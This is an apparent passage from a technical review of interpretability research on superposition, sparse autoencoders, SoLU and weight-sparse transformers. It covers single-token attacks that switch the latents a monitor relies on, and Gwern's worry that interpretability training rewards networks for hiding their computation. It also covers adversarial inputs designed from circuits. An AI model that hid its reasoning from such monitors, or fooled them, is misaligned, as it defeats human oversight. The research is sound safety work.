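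Low entropy would not guarantee robustness. Robustness depends on how far apart different values lie compared with the noise, and Conklin and Smith designed their measure to ignore the scale of the activations. Outliers would also distort the measure in larger language models. If a dimension occasionally reaches 2,600, nearly all its ordinary values fall into one bin, so the dimension appears highly compressed even if the model uses the differences between them.

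## Language models trained to be easier to read

The language models in the damage tests were not trained to keep concepts in separate neurons. Some researchers have trained models in ways that encourage this separation, by changing how neurons interact or how many connections they have. (SAEs, by contrast, analyse a model after training and leave it unchanged.) If distributing concepts is useful, these models should be less capable or less robust than ordinary ones. A less capable model predicts ordinary text less well, or needs more computing power to predict it equally well. A less robust model suffers more from the same damage, noise or attack than an ordinary model of equal capability. The developers measured capability carefully but hardly looked at this kind of robustness. Zhang and colleagues reported that monosemantic fine-tuning improved what they called robustness, but they measured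 whether a model kept its safety behaviour.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function acts on each neuron separately, while theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of the neurons' inputs. Softmax converts it into positive shares that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its entry, and SoLU multiplies each entry by its share. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same magnitude, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature in one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four loses three-quarters of it, so training should favour features that line up with neurons.

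SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization step after SoLU. This step subtracts the average of the list and divides by its standard deviation. With it, models with 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers read the text that most activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Among models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in ordinary models and about 60% in models trained to be easier to read. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only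 from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons per model, so this difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two kinds of model, so competition between neurons was not the only cause of the gain. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the measure, because it tests whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active, and they found they could infer less from this than they had hoped about its weaker activations.

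### How normalization let superposition return

Layer normalization removes information about the list's overall size, which SoLU had reduced for spread features. For example, one feature might be spread over the first two of four neurons, while another is represented only by the fourth.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread feature | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
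| Single-neuron feature | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 3.8) | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) |
| Both | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.6) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

Normalization completely restores the spread feature when it is alone, so that the first and third neurons differ by 2, but they differ by only 0.03 when the other feature is also present. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have two such tiers of features, and that the spread ones affect the output mainly when no single-neuron feature is active.

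They looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, far more examples failed to fit it after normalization than before. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which examples were which, but the result is what one would expect if other features were passing through in small activations.

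The 30% to 50% penalty may therefore be roughly how much superposition helped these models. Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition, although some of it may come from normalization fixing problems with the scale of activations, which was their original reason for adding it. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more neurons. But they warn that anyone who looked only at the activations before normalization could miss the hidden features and believe they had found everything.

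The researchers compared the models' loss and their scores on seven benchmarks, but did not delete neurons, add noise or attack the models. SoLU could plausibly make a model more vulnerable to deleted neurons, because moving a feature into a single neuron makes deleting that neuron more harmful. It could also plausibly protect against some noise. If one neuron has an input of 4, SoLU shrinks noise of 0.5 in another neuron's input to about 0.01.

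### Whether interpretability has to cost performance

*Interpretability isn't Free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a general lesson from SoLU. It argues that training pushes a network to use every neuron as fully as possible. If the trained network represents more concepts than it has neurons, sharing neurons between concepts must have been useful, and a network of the same size and architecture that gives each neuron one meaning should perform worse. Adding neurons would not end the sharing, because the network could always reduce its loss a little further by representing finer distinctions. The author describes this as an intuitive model and is not confident in its conclusions.

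A reply to the post suggests how models might be made interpretable without performing worse. Training may get stuck in a solution that is not the best available, and encouraging modules with clear interfaces might help it reach a better one. If so, the way a trained network uses its neurons does not prove that a more readable arrangement would perform worse.

The post also quotes a reaction to SoLU by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who worries that every method of this kind rewards networks for hiding their real computation. Gwern compares this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information in its images. The layer normalization result looks like a mild case, since some features seem to have moved to where the researchers were not measuring.

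Even if the post is right that capability would fall, its argument doesn't establish by how much. Giving up a distinction that reduces the loss only slightly would also raise the loss only slightly. The argument also leaves out robustness. By the bound of Thomas and colleagues, interference and noise use up the same margin, so a model that gave up superposition could become worse at predicting text but better at withstanding noise.

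### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At most points in the network, the researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

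When connections are scarce, spreading a concept across many dimensions uses up a large share of them. Each neuron that reads a concept in full needs 100 incoming weights if the concept occupies 100 dimensions of the residual stream, but only one if it occupies a single dimension.

To find out how a model performs a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then trained an on/off switch for each node, which could be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value. The training rewarded performing the task well with few nodes on, and the nodes left on formed the circuit for that task. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect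 its nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value.

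Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit ruined it. But only some of the nodes Gao and colleagues checked had exactly one meaning across all the training data, and in complicated tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful even under these constraints.

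A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. It compares the OpenAI coding model with a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and with the dense Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. This result does not show how well the models would tolerate losing those weights.

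### The price in capability and compute

When the total number of weights, including zeros, was fixed, keeping fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Gao and colleagues have not managed to extend this trend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

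Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Some of the extra computation comes from the hardware and the training method rather than from separating concepts. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the units that do this on Nvidia's H100 chip have about 16 times the throughput of the units that can handle scattered weights. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

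They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A sparse model could therefore help researchers understand a model that people use, without replacing it.

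### Attacks, copies and rounding in sparse models

Gao and colleagues used one circuit to design adversarial inputs. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment or a very long list should therefore cause errors. For example, two open brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, the same as one among 20.

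Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on the complete model and on dense models of similar capability. The sparse model helped the researchers find a weakness that the dense models shared, and such knowledge helps attackers as much as defenders. The researchers did not compare how easily attacks succeed on the two kinds of model, so the experiment does not show which is more robust.

The same circuit contains some redundancy, even though weights are scarce. Two successive attention layers write nearly proportional signals for nesting depth to the same dimension. Replacing the second layer's signal with a rescaled copy of the first's raised the loss by 0.0007, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004. The second signal therefore mostly repeats the first in an easily read form, as the theory of copied codes allows. But the model does worse without the second signal unless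 the first is strengthened to compensate.

The closest experiment to a noise test replaced every value in a circuit with one of two levels, fitted separately for each node. The circuits could often still perform their tasks. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more nonzero weights generally had circuits that did better, but these circuits were also larger. This hints that denser models might tolerate rounded activations better. However, the results were noisy, and the experiment was designed to test whether a node carries more than on/off information.

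Deleting weights at random would be a fairer test of robustness, but Gao and colleagues did not try it. Suppose a task needs nine weights in a sparse model and 144 in a dense one, and someone deletes 1% of each model's nonzero weights at random. The deletion would remove at least one of the needed weights about 9% of the time in the sparse model and about 76% of the time in the dense one. Such a loss would probably break the sparse circuit but might barely change the dense one, which is the same trade-off as in the hundred-neuron example.

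### More neurons with the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, found a case where less sharing improved accuracy. They trained a small network until it had nearly stopped improving, then split each neuron into two or more sub-neurons and divided its incoming weights among them. Copying the outgoing weights to each sub-neuron added weights, so they removed the smallest ones to restore the original number. They then trained both the split and the original network further.

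One task used a logical formula with 32 inputs in eight groups of four. The answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on. Kong and colleagues call each group a clause and treat it as a feature. The other tasks were image classification, some of which used features from CLIP.

| Task | Neurons before the split | Accuracy without a split | Accuracy after a split guided by features |
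|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | 8 | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| Photographs of clothing | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% |
| Photographs of clothing | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP features | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP features | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% |

The gains were largest where a few neurons had to handle many features, and shrank as the network grew. Random splits did about as well on the images, where the researchers had to guess the features, and reached 88.7% on the formula. Kong and colleagues conclude that reducing collisions between features matters more than assigning each feature correctly. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights, but whose sub-neurons could share inputs, generally did worse, which supports this conclusion.

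Their theory predicts that a random split will probably leave each clause whole in at least one neuron, but only if the original network has more than

αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε)

neurons. Here α is the number of sub-neurons per neuron, k the inputs per clause, C the number of clauses and ε the accepted risk of failure. For two sub-neurons per neuron and a 5% risk, the formula task needs 41 neurons, and the network had eight. When a neuron's 32 inputs are divided evenly at random, a clause stays together about 10% of the time, so the chance that none of the eight neurons keeps it whole is around 43%. This may be why random splitting fell short of the guided split.

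The evidence for less polysemanticity is mixed. One measure sums how much of a dimension each clause does not share with other clauses, and with eight clauses it rose from 3.9 to 7.0 out of a possible 8. The cosine similarity between neurons' weights also fell, from 0.29 to 0.15. That fall is less informative, because two neurons that each keep a random half of their inputs share about a quarter of all inputs, which would roughly halve the similarity without any learning.

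These results show that a network can reduce sharing and gain accuracy without gaining weights. They do not refute *Interpretability isn't Free*, which assumes a fixed architecture, because the split networks have more neurons. Kong and colleagues did not test language models, and their main experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data, without noise, deletions or attacks. Lower overlap should leave an attacker fewer indirect routes, as in the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, but that would need a separate test.

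*DUNE* (2026) also splits polysemantic neurons, giving each concept its own sub-neuron, but aims to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. To the extent that it succeeds, robustness to noisy and adversarial inputs stays the same, as it does under a rotation. Only the effect of deletion changes, because deleting a sub-neuron would affect one concept rather than the several affected by deleting the original neuron.

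### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it can have many more neurons without more computation per token. That should reduce the pressure for features to share neurons. Gao and colleagues also predict that dividing a model into experts would let it keep more nonzero weights before it started to compute with overlapping features.

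Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using an extension of the 2022 toy model. They compared a dense network with 20 dimensions for 100 features to networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. In the divided networks, a small learned layer called a router chooses which experts compress and rebuild each input.

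The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as experts were added. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, and the mixtures tended to represent about as many features as they had dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues call this greater monosemanticity, but they mean less superposition, and the features inside an expert could still be out of alignment with its individual neurons.

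In these experiments, none of which used a language model, the dense network rebuilt its inputs more accurately than the mixtures of experts at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The abstract's suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore optimistic for this comparison. But the comparison also put the mixtures at a disadvantage, because both kinds of network had the same total number of weights and the mixtures used only some of theirs on each input. In smaller tests with equal numbers of active weights, and only two or three features, most experts again had less superposition than the dense network.

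The comparisons also used undisturbed inputs, so they do not measure whether robustness improved or worsened. Keeping interference inside each expert should limit what an attacker can do through overlapping features. However, the router creates a weak point, because a small change near the boundary between two experts could route the input to an expert that does not represent the right features. Losing an expert would also remove every feature that only that expert represents. The collapse of Qwen3-30B-A3B after losing three experts affected its output in general, so it is not an example of losing specific features.

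## Recovering individual concepts from distributed activity

Researchers have to recover concepts from whatever representations training produces, because developers do not train most language models to be interpretable. They may want to detect one concept, explain its effects, or list every concept in the model. Some ways of distributing concepts interfere with these aims more than others.

### Reading along a known direction

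A linear probe can read a concept spread over many neurons along one direction as easily as a local one. Redundancy makes detection easier, because a probe can average several copies or rely on the cleanest one. It also need not complicate an inventory of features. In the copied code from the first section, neurons 1 and 2 always have the same value, so the feature they carry is still a single direction. Redundancy mainly harms causal explanation, because spare copies, like self-repair, can make an ablated concept look unimportant even when the model depends on it.

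Features stored along overlapping directions can still be read accurately. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction that reads it. If a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), reading along the "cat" direction also picks up 0.6 times the strength of "happy". But a probe of (1, −0.75) returns 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy", and a probe of (0, 1.25) returns 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy".

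This correction makes the readings slightly more sensitive to noise. A small error in the activations shifts a linear reading proportionally (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026). Both corrected probes have a length of 1.25, so independent noise on the neurons affects them 25% more than it would probes for perpendicular directions.

### Two features in one dimension

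Probes can cancel overlap exactly only if there are at least as many dimensions as features. The first section mentioned two independent on/off features that share one dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues use this case to show how much depends on the decoder. If each feature is present with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). The covariance of f₁ with h is also p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice as large, because both features contribute to it. The squared correlation is therefore

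[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = ½

which is the share of each feature's variance that the best linear readout explains, whatever the value of p. The ReLU readout's average squared error is p², the chance that both features are present, so it explains

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

| Chance that each feature is present | Variance explained by the best linear readout | Variance explained by the ReLU readout |
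|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |

A probe can detect f₁ more reliably than the linear result suggests. A probe that classifies text compares its weighted sum with a threshold, and testing whether h exceeds ½ identifies f₁ correctly unless f₂ is also present. If each feature is present 1% of the time, this probe misses one in a hundred occurrences of f₁. The missing half of the variance matters to someone who needs the feature's value from a weighted sum alone.

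### How much width a readout needs

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. A width proportional to k² log m is enough for a single linear map to recover every feature's value within a fixed error, for every combination of active features. They also prove that the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k), so the required width grows almost quadratically with k.

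Sparse optimization needs far less width than a linear map. It is a nonlinear method from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. Given an activation vector and the feature directions, it searches for the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the vector exactly. With suitable directions, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, where m is the number of stored features and k is the number active at once. Ten times as many active features therefore require roughly a hundred times the width with a linear map, but only about ten times with sparse optimization. With either method, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with width if k stays fixed.

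The required width grows with the square of k because interference from the active features adds up. If every pair of features overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together shift any reading by less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlap below ε/k takes a width of about (k/ε)². The logarithm appears because even the largest overlap among all the features must stay below ε/k.

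This guarantee covers even combinations in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. In most combinations the overlaps partly cancel, which is also why Thomas and colleagues' weaker guarantee allowed so many more active items than their strict one. With random directions, the overlaps then total around √(k/d), so a width proportional to k is again enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

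Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each probe hardly reduces the width required. The ReLU made a large difference in the two-feature example because that readout only had to be right on average, so it could be wrong in the rare case when both features are present. Garg and colleagues require accuracy for every combination of features, including that one.

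The choice of decoder also affects what finding a feature implies about the model. A neuron in the next layer applies a simple function to a weighted sum, so it is subject to roughly the same requirement as a linear decoder. Sparse optimization might recover features that the next layer cannot read in one step, so a researcher who found them would still have to show that the model uses them.

### Learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder

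Sparse optimization requires a list of feature directions, and nobody has such a list for a trained language model. An SAE tries to learn the directions and read the features at the same time. From an activation vector h, it computes the latents z and an approximate copy ĥ:

z = φ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = Wₐz + bₐ

Here φ is a function that sets most latents to zero, such as a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest values. Each column of Wₐ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ. The ReLU version usually adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents, so that few are active at once.

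The crowded code from the first section, with three directions 120° apart in a plane, shows what the encoder can and cannot recover. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each of those directions, then applies a ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. When the first two are present, the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right features at half strength. When all three are equally strong, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish these two cases.

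*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes the optimistic case for this approach, arguing that a network trained on a classification task should represent the variables behind its data linearly. If few variables are active at once, sparse coding can then recover them even when they outnumber the representation's dimensions. Because nobody knows the true variables, researchers judge the result by how interpretable people find it.

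Earlier work on word vectors supports the last step. In a study that Klindt and colleagues cite, people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the original dimensions and 71% when they came from a sparse code. In another study, a sparse code raised precision on an interpretability task from 46% to 92%. The first step is harder to check because it assumes the network retains every variable and that every variable matters for its task.

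Researchers have since trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Shi and colleagues. The latents are often easy to describe in words, but that does not show that they are the model's own features.

### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can lower its training loss by splitting one feature into several latents. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two features, which formed round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Makelov and colleagues also examined the task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. A binary property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents. These latents responded to mostly separate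 sets of prompts, and the sets had no obvious meaning.

Absorption leaves a concept's latent inactive on some inputs where the concept is present. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". On "short", both should be active, for a total activation of 2 if each has the value 1. The SAE can instead add the "begins with S" direction to the "short" latent's direction and leave the general latent at zero. The reconstruction is identical, but the total activation falls to 1, or to about 1.4 if every direction must have length 1. A sparsity penalty on total activation therefore favors a general latent that is inactive on particular words it should detect.

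Chanin and colleagues found an example of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S agreed well with a probe for that property but did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active. Setting the word's latent to zero reduced the correct first letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose as SAEs became wider or sparser. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and the tests covered only first letters.

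Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent feature absorption by building a dictionary in nested groups, so that a small group of general latents has to reconstruct the activations without help from more specific ones. They compare well with other designs on an absorption benchmark. But the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, and a good score does not show that the model has the same hierarchy.

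Splitting and absorption can both occur without superposition. The two clusters shared 100 dimensions with no other features, and absorption can occur even when the two features are at right angles. Giving a model more dimensions would not remove the incentive to split or absorb features, because that incentive comes from how the SAE is trained.

Games allow a more direct test of what an SAE misses, because researchers know which properties of the board a model should track. SAEs scored 0.48 on one measure of coverage for a chess-playing model, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information in a linearly readable form, though the probes had the advantage of being trained on labels for these properties.

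### Different latents from different runs

If SAEs found a model's true features, two runs with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Shi and colleagues report one comparison in which 94% of the latents from one run had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but matched directions can still be about 45° apart. Agreement also depends on the training objective. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features on each run, while those also trained to reconstruct activations were more stable.

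Autoencoders that learn different latents in each training run may still capture the same structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents reappearing in independent runs carried most of the useful signal. The others had weak effects individually, but together they spanned subspaces that did reappear. *SALVE* (2025) reports a similar result for a classifier. Ten autoencoders learned distinct sets of latents, yet using them to suppress the classifier's classes produced nearly identical accuracy curves, and the same classes were hardest to suppress each time.

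Even without superposition, a subspace can have many equally good sets of axes. In the rotated two-neuron code, rare features would trace out two lines that an SAE could find. But if both features were always present with bell-curve values, the points would form a round cloud, and no pair of axes would fit the activations better than another. The model might still use definite directions for the concepts, but reconstruction alone could not find those directions.

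Changing the number of latents in an SAE also changes what they represent. Researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using only about four active latents for each. Many of the original latents therefore looked like combinations of simpler ones, although the researchers did not test whether GPT-2 uses either set.

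Korznikov and colleagues tested how much common evaluations depend on learned directions. They trained SAEs on real activations but kept some of the directions at or near their random starting values.

| Evaluation | Trained SAE | SAE with random or nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
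| Editing a property through the latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random SAEs still learned their thresholds and whichever matrix was free to change. They also did worse on some tests, and their disadvantage grew when a detector could use five latents. In separate work by Makelov and colleagues, SAEs with fixed random directions were much worse at controlling GPT-2's name-copying circuit. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, while precise control of a known computation is better evidence.

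People can also easily conclude that a direction represents a single concept when it mixes many features, because the sentences that activate it most may still have something in common. In a study of the language model BERT, annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a direction. They found one for 80% of single coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

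### What the latents leave out

SAEs do not fully reconstruct the activations. On Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a formula for the unexplained share:

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes the researchers tested.

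A linear map can partly predict the remainder from the original activations, so the remainder is not just noise. Some of it may consist of rare features that a larger SAE would find. Some may consist of dense features, which are active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from representing dense features, and a larger dictionary would not necessarily fix that.

Variance also doesn't measure importance. When researchers described a circuit with latents and then removed the part of the residual stream that the latents didn't explain, performance dropped severely. Conversely, one SAE devoted 593 latents to a single high-variance direction that had no effect after the first token, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two.

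Latents can be useful for causal work despite these gaps. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to identify people's professions from text. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to use gender. The researchers identified 67 latents that influenced its answers, and a person who inspected them judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents had no effect.

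The person knew which signal to look for, and the experiment covered only one binary task. But the experiment shows that a researcher can use latents to separate two concepts without a complete list. SAEs are less useful for detecting a concept chosen in advance. In a comparison on 500 concepts, linear probes and other supervised methods outperformed SAEs.

### Small changes to the input

A monitor built on latents should give similar readings for inputs with similar meanings. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They changed or added a single token, using gradients to find promising candidates and then testing them. To compare two inputs, they measured the share of the most active latents that both inputs had in common.

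One token was often enough to change most of the reading. It could cut the overlap with the original input's latents to between 20% and 30%, or nearly double the overlap with an unrelated input. When the researchers targeted a particular latent, they could switch it on or off in more than 60% of cases, and attempts to switch one off succeeded about 90% of the time. They usually could not switch on the latents that were least active on an input, perhaps because many of these never activate.

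Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the same models to find out whether the attacks had changed the models' own representations or only the SAEs' descriptions of them. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether a review was positive. On attacked inputs, the probes' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases did not rise at all. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks hardly affect the models' own representations.

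That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The search looked for tokens that changed the latents, and the probes might also have failed if someone had run the same search against them. A property like harmfulness depends on a whole sentence, so replacing one word in fifteen usually preserves it, whereas some latents represent individual words and should change when the word does. The rest of the activation vector may have changed even though the probes show that one broad direction survived.

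A second test involves no attack, so it avoids the first problem. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, these versions shared only 66% to 73% of their most active latents with the originals. However, none of the individual latents that the researchers tracked switched on or off. These were the latents with the highest or lowest activity, so strong latents may be fairly stable while weaker ones near the threshold switch on and off.

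Absorption and splitting could explain some of this instability. If the latent for one word has absorbed a general concept and the latent for its synonym has not, swapping the words will switch the general latent on or off, even if the model represents the concept equally well in both cases. The same model could then appear robust when measured with a probe and fragile when measured with an SAE. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

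### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts have an order or a shape that a list of separate directions leaves out. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe can still detect Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others. An SAE can give each day its own latent with a clear label. But someone reading the seven labels would not learn that the model places Sunday next to Monday, which it might need to work out dates.

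Shi and colleagues report that researchers have found circular representations of days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Copying only the circular part of a layer's activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying all of them. GPT-2 Small also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle does not show that the model can use it.

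Larger dictionaries may split curved features into more pieces without describing them better. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of five designs spread curved features over far more latents than the features had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Each latent could be interpreted on its own, but a researcher would have to work out which ones belonged together. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed for colors, days and temperatures, while grouping them by how often they were active together worked.

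A circle could have a plane to itself, in which case this problem seems to have little to do with redundancy or superposition. But Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features, one for each month, into fewer dimensions. That circle is a product of superposition and is better described as twelve separate concepts. We can't tell which description is right from the shape of the activations alone.

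### Whether there is a complete list to find

A layer with 100 on/off features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to study one by one. But if the features combine freely and keep their meanings, a person only has to understand the 100 features. Olah therefore thinks that understanding neural networks requires decomposing them into independent components, and that this is possible where their representations are compositional. Superposition makes the components harder to separate, but the argument still holds because overlapping directions can have fixed meanings.

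The argument shows why such components would be useful, but not that everything in a trained model has this form. This is the main objection in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Smith accepts that models represent many features as directions but doubts that they represent all features this way. A separate assumption is that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. A long enough catalog of features would describe the whole model only if both assumptions held.

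Part of the objection is that it is unclear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and there may be no fact about which is simpler. If a model represents colors and shapes separately, as in Thorpe's semi-local code, a large SAE might still learn one latent for each colored shape. The list of latents would become more precise but hide the structure that Olah's argument relies on. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for every piece of training data.

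Other features may have a clear function but no meaning in terms of the text. Smith gives the example of a program's loop counter, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program. Methods that describe a latent by the text that activates it would probably mislabel such a feature or dismiss it as uninterpretable. Smith saw something related in small Pythia models. Latents that acted as general signals for singular and plural nouns in one circuit looked much more specialized when judged by the text that activated them most.

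A model may also know something without representing it anywhere. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. A chess program could move knights correctly through the interaction of many small rules, with no feature that represents how knights move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move based on a long search. The program represents the decision, but the reasons for it exist only in the search as a whole.

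These three objections would apply even without redundancy or superposition. A network with one neuron per variable could still contain a loop counter, follow rules it never represents, or divide dogs into breeds arbitrarily. Making such a network's code more local would not produce a complete list of its concepts. Smith also cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, an even more general objection to the project.

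The objections are stronger against guarantees than against individual discoveries. Researchers can't use a list of a model's features to prove that it will never deceive anyone unless they know that deception requires a feature on the list. But one well-tested feature might be enough to show that a particular model is being deceptive. Smith's clearest examples of tacit knowledge come from chess and biology rather than from language models, and the essay says that a literal tree search inside a language model's weights would be surprising. It is therefore an open question how much of what language models know is tacit.

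### Concepts a model can put into words

A less ambitious inventory would cover only the representations a model can express. Shi and colleagues describe a July 2026 report by Gurnee and others that builds such an inventory without training an SAE. For each token in the vocabulary and each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over many texts gives one direction per token. These directions outnumber the dimensions, so they overlap, and the researchers describe an activation by combining a few of them.

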